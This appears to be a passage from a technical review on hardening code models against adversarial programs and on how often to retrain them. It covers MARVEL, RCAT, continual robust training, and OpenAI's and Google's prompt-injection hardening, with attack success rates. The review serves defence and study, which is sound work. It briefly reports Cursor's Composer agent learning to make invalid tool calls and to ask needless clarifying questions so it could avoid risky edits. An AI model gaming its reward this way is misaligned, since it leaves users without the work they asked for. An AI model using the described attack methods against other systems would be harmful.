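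The MARVEL paper reports that clean accuracy stayed within 2.43% of the original, but its detailed results range from a loss of 1.47 points to a gain of 3.03. The largest gain is only four more correct answers on an authorship test of 132 programs. The largest loss is on a test of 15,000 Java programs and is unlikely to be a sampling accident. CodeBERT's accuracy on that test fell from 97.06% to 95.59%, a 50% increase in errors on ordinary code. By the break-even formula, MARVEL still improves overall accuracy on this task if more than about 7% of inputs are ALERT attacks.

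MARVEL also protects vulnerability detection less than its average results would indicate. With MARVEL, the MHM attack still succeeded against 69.9% of CodeBERT's correct predictions on this task, down from 71.1%, and the CODA attack succeeded against 80.2%, down from 97.8%.

### Why the clean copy matters

Wang and colleagues removed parts of MARVEL in turn on the authorship task to find out which were responsible. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ALERT's success rate, in per cent.

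| Version | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 81.8 / 38.0 | 77.3 / 61.8 | 86.4 / 45.6 |
| One model, trained on noisy code | 78.8 / 20.0 | 68.9 / 40.5 | 79.6 / 64.9 |
| Two copies, both trained on noisy code | 77.3 / 7.6 | 72.0 / 39.0 | 80.3 / 12.2 |
| MARVEL, clean copy used alone | 82.6 / 15.6 | 82.6 / 50.5 | 87.1 / 24.4 |
| MARVEL, both copies | 82.6 / 9.2 | 80.3 / 28.6 | 86.4 / 11.5 |

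Training one model on noisy code lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and adding a second noisy copy did not fix the loss. Clean accuracy recovered for all three models when one copy was trained on clean code. The exact figures are unreliable with 132 test programs, but the pattern is good evidence that the clean copy protects accuracy. This fits earlier results for mixing clean and adversarial data. A single model trained on half-clean, half-noisy batches might have the same benefit, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

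The scores may overstate MARVEL's performance in two ways. First, the authorship dataset has no validation set, and the comparison of α values uses test accuracy. Second, the random noise makes the system's answers less consistent, which can mislead an attack that relies on small changes in those answers. An attacker who averages several answers to the same input might do better.

Using the clean copy alone avoids the noise and roughly halves the memory needed in deployment. In this test, it kept all of the clean accuracy but lost some robustness. The full system took about four times as long to train and run as an ordinarily fine-tuned model and used about twice the memory. For CodeBERT on the authorship task, training took 5.7 times as long.

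### Embedding perturbation in larger models

Perturbing embeddings takes much less computation than searching for words, and the saving matters more as models grow. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues perturbed embeddings to train general language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests under attack. Their attack needed 20 forward and backward passes per example, compared with 2,570 for an earlier method that searched for words, and the whole training run needed at least 299 times less computation.

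Training on perturbed embeddings also protected the models against attacks made of real words, although some attacks still worked. Larger perturbations made the models more robust but lowered their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Standard benchmarks understated the loss. With one of the two training methods, Phi-3-mini's MMLU score fell only from 69.4% to 67.3%, but the share of 40 harmless requests it answered fell from 97.5% to 65%. The model had learned to refuse commands phrased like the harmful ones in its training data. With the other method, it still answered 90% of the harmless requests. A team that hardens a coding assistant should therefore measure clean accuracy on requests phrased the way developers phrase them.

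None of these tests involved code, and the code results come from much smaller models. He and colleagues used encoders with about 125 million parameters, which they consider practical for tasks such as finding duplicate code. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* includes the larger Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, but describes contrastive training only for the ContraBERT models.

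Code generation also raises a problem that classification does not. If an attack renames `count` to `packet`, a vulnerability detector should give the same answer as before, but a completion model should now write `packet`. A perturbed embedding doesn't correspond to any word the model could write. A related difficulty arose in SPACE's question-answering tests, where renaming identifiers in the code required changing them in the questions and answers too. A team adapting SPACE to a code generator would have to either decide what the correct output is for a name that doesn't exist or perturb only names that the output doesn't use.

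## How often to retrain a deployed code model

Nobody appears to have published a tested interval for adversarially retraining a code model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its coding models several times a day, but it trains them on users' reactions and doesn't mention adversarial programs. OpenAI and Google train models to resist attacks that use hidden instructions rather than altered programs, and neither states an interval. A team therefore has to work out its own schedule from how fast its model gets worse, what retraining costs and what an update might break.

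### Fixed intervals and triggers

A team can retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a month, or wait for a trigger. A schedule needs little monitoring, because the team only has to test each new version before deploying it. But the team will sometimes retrain when nothing has changed, and a serious weakness may remain unfixed until the next date. Retraining on a trigger avoids both problems, provided the team notices the change.

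| Trigger | What the team has to monitor |
|---|---|
| A new kind of attack | Published research, incident reports and its own attempts to break the model |
| A fall in robust accuracy | Regular re-run attacks on the deployed model |
| A new base model | The supplier's releases, and the new model's clean and robust scores before the switch |
| A change in the code users write | A labelled sample of recent inputs, or indirect signs such as how often users accept suggestions |

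A deployed model's weights don't change, so running the same attack on the same programs will give the same robust accuracy, apart from randomness in the attack's search. The score can fall only if the team uses newer programs or a better attack, so the team has to keep updating both.

The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real drop from chance. Suppose robust accuracy was 60% at deployment and the team attacks 400 new programs each week. The standard error is about 2.4 points, so a measured drop of 5 points or more will occur by chance about 2% of the time, or about one false alarm a year.

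A new base model usually needs its own adversarial training, because the effects of the earlier training are stored in the old model's weights. A company that rents a closed model can only test the new version before switching and change the inputs it sends.

Changes in users' code can make a deployed model perform worse even without an attacker. Such changes may partly explain why the package detector of Montaruli and colleagues did worse on later uploads than on its benchmark. A team that retrains for this reason should still include adversarial programs in the training data, because fine-tuning on clean code alone can erase robustness, as it largely did for CLAW.

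A team can also combine the two approaches, by retraining on triggers and setting a maximum interval in case its monitoring misses something.

### An illustrative cost model

The model below is an illustration and isn't fitted to any data. Suppose that each retraining costs *C*, that there is no loss from attacks or outdated training data immediately afterwards, and that the weekly loss then grows by *r* each week. Over *T* weeks the loss adds up to *rT*²/2, so the average weekly cost is

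$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{rT}{2}$$

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, at

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{r}}$$

If *C* is 8 and *r* is 1, the best interval is four weeks and the average cost is 2 + 2 = 4 a week. Retraining every two weeks or every eight weeks costs 5 a week, only 25% more, so rough estimates of *C* and *r* are good enough. The best interval grows with the square root of *C*, so overestimating *C* by a factor of four only doubles the interval.

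The assumption of steady growth suits gradual changes in users' code, but a new attack can cause a sudden jump. Suppose an attack appears at a random time and causes a loss of 3 units a week until the team retrains. On a four-week schedule, the attack stays unfixed for two weeks on average, for an average loss of 6 units. A team that detects the attack and retrains within half a week loses at most 1.5 units. Triggered retraining is therefore better for new attacks, while a schedule may be enough for slow change.

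Retraining may also fail to bring the loss back to zero, since some attacks will still work. If the remaining loss is constant, the best interval stays the same but the average cost is higher. If the loss levels off between retrainings, the formula overstates the loss from a long wait. Attackers may also look for new weaknesses whenever a new version comes out, so *r* may depend on how often the team retrains.

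Finally, *C* should include any damage the update does. If breaking things that users relied on raises *C* from 8 to 18, the best interval lengthens from four weeks to six.

### What developers publish about their updates

Cursor Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collect the data for the next training step. Speed matters because the training method, a form of reinforcement learning, needs suggestions from the current model. Suggestions go out of date when the weights change, much as adversarial programs do.

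In a simplified version of the reward, the model scores 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. It therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

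Cursor's coding agent, Composer, gets a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). Cursor tests each checkpoint for regressions before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

Rapid retraining also created new faults. Composer began making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls instead of penalising them. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits, and Cursor noticed this only because it monitored how often the agent edited code.

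These are effects of ordinary retraining, and neither post mentions adversarial retraining. User feedback might help a model cope with typos, because people complain when the model misunderstands them. Feedback is less likely to reveal an attack that users don't notice, such as one that hides a vulnerability.

OpenAI's published work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or a code repository. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of a trigger for retraining. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack its browser agent. When that model found a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trained the agent against them and released the new checkpoint to all users. The company describes this as a continuous cycle but states no interval and gives no figures for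 ordinary performance.

By July 2026 OpenAI was also hardening each new model before release. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company developed progressively stronger attackers over six months and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.3. The latest, also called GPT-Red, trained against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. Wallace (2026) writes in *GPT‑Red* that this took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which few other developers could afford.

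On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often. OpenAI says the model's normal capabilities were unaffected but gives no figures.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 against similar attacks. Researchers generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with responses that ignored the injected instructions, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. Across three attacks and two scenarios, the average attack success rate fell from 89% for Gemini 2.0 to 42% for Gemini 2.5, though other differences between the two models may account for some of the drop.

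Google's results also show why a retraining trigger should rely on attacks re-run against the current model. Attack success on 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. But when the researchers attacked Gemini 2.5 afresh, one method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a calendar scenario that they had left out of training. They report no unacceptable loss of ordinary performance and cite a score that matched other top models on a public leaderboard. They don't compare Gemini 2.5 with a version that skipped the hardening, so the hardening's effect on ordinary performance is unknown.

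### How much current code generators need it

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measured how far a task description has to change before a model writes incorrect code. They generated variants of each description and tested them from nearest to farthest from the original until one produced incorrect code. Smaller changes caused failures on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multithreading. A team testing for a fall in robustness should therefore include its users' hardest tasks.

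The size of the problem is harder to judge from this work because it tested Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B, all far behind the generators in use in late 2026. Newer models are also sensitive to typos, but if one prompt in ten contained typos like those in Yang, Nguyen and colleagues' tests, overall pass@1 would fall by only about 1 point for GPT-5 and 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Retraining could recover at most that much, so typos alone rarely justify retraining a strong generator.

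Deliberate attacks are a stronger reason to retrain. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red found a successful prompt injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Small security classifiers are vulnerable too, but hardening two of Štorek and colleagues' three vulnerability detectors didn't help against a re-run attack. For such models, a team should confirm that retraining improves robustness before deciding how often to do it.

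### What an update can break

A new model can be more accurate on average and still fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. These failures are called negative flips. Suppose a team tests both models on the same 1,000 inputs, and the old model gets 800 right. The new model corrects 25 of the old errors but makes 20 new ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 80.5%, but 2% of the inputs are negative flips.

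People who depended on those 20 inputs will find the new model worse. The gain is also uncertain, since a split of 25 to 20 or wider would occur by chance more than half the time if the update had no effect on accuracy.

The harm from an update depends on which predictions change. If a security scanner stops flagging a known malicious package, the team may want to reject the update regardless of its average performance. The team should keep a list of inputs that every version must get right, and review the other changed predictions before release. It should also check the alert threshold, because the old one will produce more false alarms if the new model generally gives higher scores.

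Robustness can regress in the same way. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) defines a robustness negative flip as an input on which no attack succeeded against the old model but at least one succeeds against the new one. Measuring these flips requires a fresh attack on each model.

One study compared seven robust image classifiers on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Even when the replacement model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images became vulnerable to attacks that the old model had withstood. These cases are called robustness negative flips. In one such replacement, robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but 6.3% of the images became vulnerable.

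### Training the new model to keep the old one's successes

Angioni and colleagues express the aim as a constraint:

$$\min_f\ \hat L(f,D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat L(f,D_0)\le a$$

Here *D* is the training set, *D*₀ contains the examples that the old model got right, and *L̂* is the average loss. To prevent robustness negative flips, *D*₀ instead contains the examples on which the old model withstood every permitted change, and the loss uses the most damaging change to each input. An allowance *a* of zero would permit no regression on these examples, while a small positive value leaves the new model more room to improve elsewhere.

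If the old model is independent of the new training data, adding this constraint provably doesn't slow the usual rate at which a model's error approaches the best achievable as the training set grows. That assumption will often be false in practice, because teams usually reuse much of the old training set.

Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), replaces the constraint with a penalty. It starts from a new model, *f*<sub>src</sub>, that is already better than the old one, and fine-tunes it to minimise

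$$\max_{x'}\Big[\gamma L(f(x'),y)+\alpha\,d\big(f(x'),f_{\text{src}}(x')\big)+\beta\,I(x')\,d\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on an altered input *x′*. The second keeps the model close to the better model it started from. Here *d* is half the squared distance between two models' outputs. The third pulls the model towards the old model only where the old model was right, since *I(x′)* is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The three weights sum to 1. Angioni and colleagues never set γ above 0.1, so most of the weight went to imitating the other two models.

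The tests compared RCAT with simply installing the new model across ten replacements. They also included two related methods. Positive-congruent training teaches the new model to imitate the old one on clean inputs, with extra weight where the old model was right, and the other method does the same on attacked inputs. The table gives average changes in percentage points.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Negative flips | Robust accuracy | Robustness negative flips |
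|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent training | +4.62 | −1.58 | −15.14 | +11.05 |
| The same method on attacked inputs | +2.59 | −1.12 | −4.38 | +2.16 |
| RCAT | +1.62 | −1.00 | −0.29 | −0.18 |

Positive-congruent training prevented more ordinary negative flips than the other methods but lost much of the new model's robustness, so a team that checked only clean inputs would have chosen the worst method for security. RCAT avoided most of that loss, but it reduced robustness negative flips by fewer than 4 images in 2,000, which could easily be chance. The gains on clean inputs may also come partly from the 12 extra epochs of training. Angioni and colleagues didn't rule this out by fine-tuning the new models adversarially without the penalty.

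A team using RCAT on code would replace the pixel changes with semantics-preserving transformations and run three models during training. The results on images don't yet justify that extra work. Measuring both kinds of flip requires no new training method and is worth doing for every update.

### Adding a new attack without forgetting old ones

When a new attack triggers retraining, a team can fine-tune the deployed model on that attack alone, but the model may then lose its resistance to earlier ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this on images in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against an attack that limits the total change to an image, then fine-tuned it on a second attack that distorts shapes. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy under the first attack from 69.7% to 45.5%.

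The remedy is replay, or continuing to train on the earlier attacks along with the new one. Dai and colleagues tested two versions. One runs every known attack on each image and trains on the most damaging result. The other picks one attack for each batch, with a probability proportional to the model's recent error under that attack. If the model's error is 30% under one attack and 60% under another, the second is picked twice as often.

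They also added a penalty for differences between the model's outputs on original and attacked images, similar to the one in TRADES. The table shows the classifiers after four attacks in sequence. The last was a recolouring attack, and the shape-distorting attack came two updates earlier.

| Update method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under shape distortion (%) | Accuracy under the worst of four attacks (%) | Hours for the last update |
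|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Replay, one attack per batch | 86.6 | 44.8 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
| Replay, worst attack for each image | 83.6 | 57.5 | 36.0 | 8.5 |
| Replay, one attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6 | 58.5 | 34.9 | 3.4 |

Training only on the newest attack preserved clean accuracy best but left the classifier almost defenceless against an attacker who could choose among all four attacks. Replay with the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points and raised accuracy against such an attacker by 32.4 points. By the break-even formula, it is the better choice if attackers alter more than about 8% of inputs.

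The penalty also helped before any retraining. It raised the accuracy of a classifier trained only on the first attack from 2.1% to 48.2% under the unfamiliar shape-distorting attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and doubled the initial training time. A defence of this kind limits the harm during what Dai and colleagues call the grace period, the time between the discovery of an attack and the model's recovery.

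Training from scratch on all four attacks, using the worst one for each image, took 61 hours, while the last update with replay and the penalty took 3.4 hours. If computation were the only cost of retraining, this 18-fold reduction would make the cost model's best interval about four times shorter. The two approaches gave similar robustness on CIFAR-10, but training from scratch worked better on the two other image datasets. A team could use quick updates when it finds new attacks and occasionally retrain from scratch.

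In these experiments, replay meant running the old attacks again on the current model. A team could save computation by storing old adversarial programs instead, but the words in them would gradually go out of date. A compromise that takes less computation than rerunning the attacks would be to store the transformed programs with holes and refill the holes at each retraining.

### Standard names as protection between retrainings

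Input normalisation can protect a model while it waits for its next update. The most common form replaces the names that a programmer chose with standard ones before the model receives the code. The earlier function that counts words beginning with "a" would become:

```python
def func_1(var_1):
    var_2 = 0
    for var_3 in var_1:
        if var_3.startswith("a"):
            var_2 += 1
    return var_2
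```

An attacker who renames `count` to `packet` achieves nothing because the normalised program is the same, but other edits can still work. For example, if the software numbers names in order of appearance, adding an unused variable at the top of the function shifts all the later numbers.

Gonçalves (2025), in *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, combined this defence with adversarial fine-tuning. The model, a Llama 3.2 with 1.23 billion parameters, could already detect vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions with normalised names. Its F1 was 66% on unaltered functions and 59% on functions with random changes such as renaming, dead code and rewritten loops. Adversarial fine-tuning raised F1 on the changed functions to 65%. With normalisation added, F1 was 63%.

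The 2-point drop is uncertain because the test set had about 1,000 functions, which gives a standard error of around 1.5 points. It may also be avoidable, since the adversarial fine-tuning used programs with only half of their variables renamed, and the model was no longer training on the kind of input it would receive in use. Gonçalves doesn't report the hardened model's F1 on unaltered code, so the full loss of clean accuracy isn't known.

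A team that wants to be able to turn on normalisation between retrainings has to train the model with it beforehand. For code2vec, hiding variable names only at inference lowered F1 about twice as much as hiding them during training as well. Outlier detection lowered F1 less, but an attacker can adapt to it.

It is also a poor fit for code generation, because a completion model needs the real names to write code that matches the rest of the file, so the software would have to restore them afterwards. For agents, the nearest equivalent is a change to the prompt. When Google's researchers added a warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt not to reveal private information, the success rate of one attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning needs no retraining, but it can get in the way when a user wants to share the information.

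The cost model gives a way to decide whether such a defence is worthwhile. Suppose normalisation halves the growth of the weekly loss, so *r* falls from 1 to 0.5. With *C* still at 8, the best interval rises from 4 weeks to about 5.7, and the average weekly cost falls from 4 to about 2.8. Normalisation is then worthwhile if the drop in clean accuracy adds less than about 1.2 to the weekly cost.
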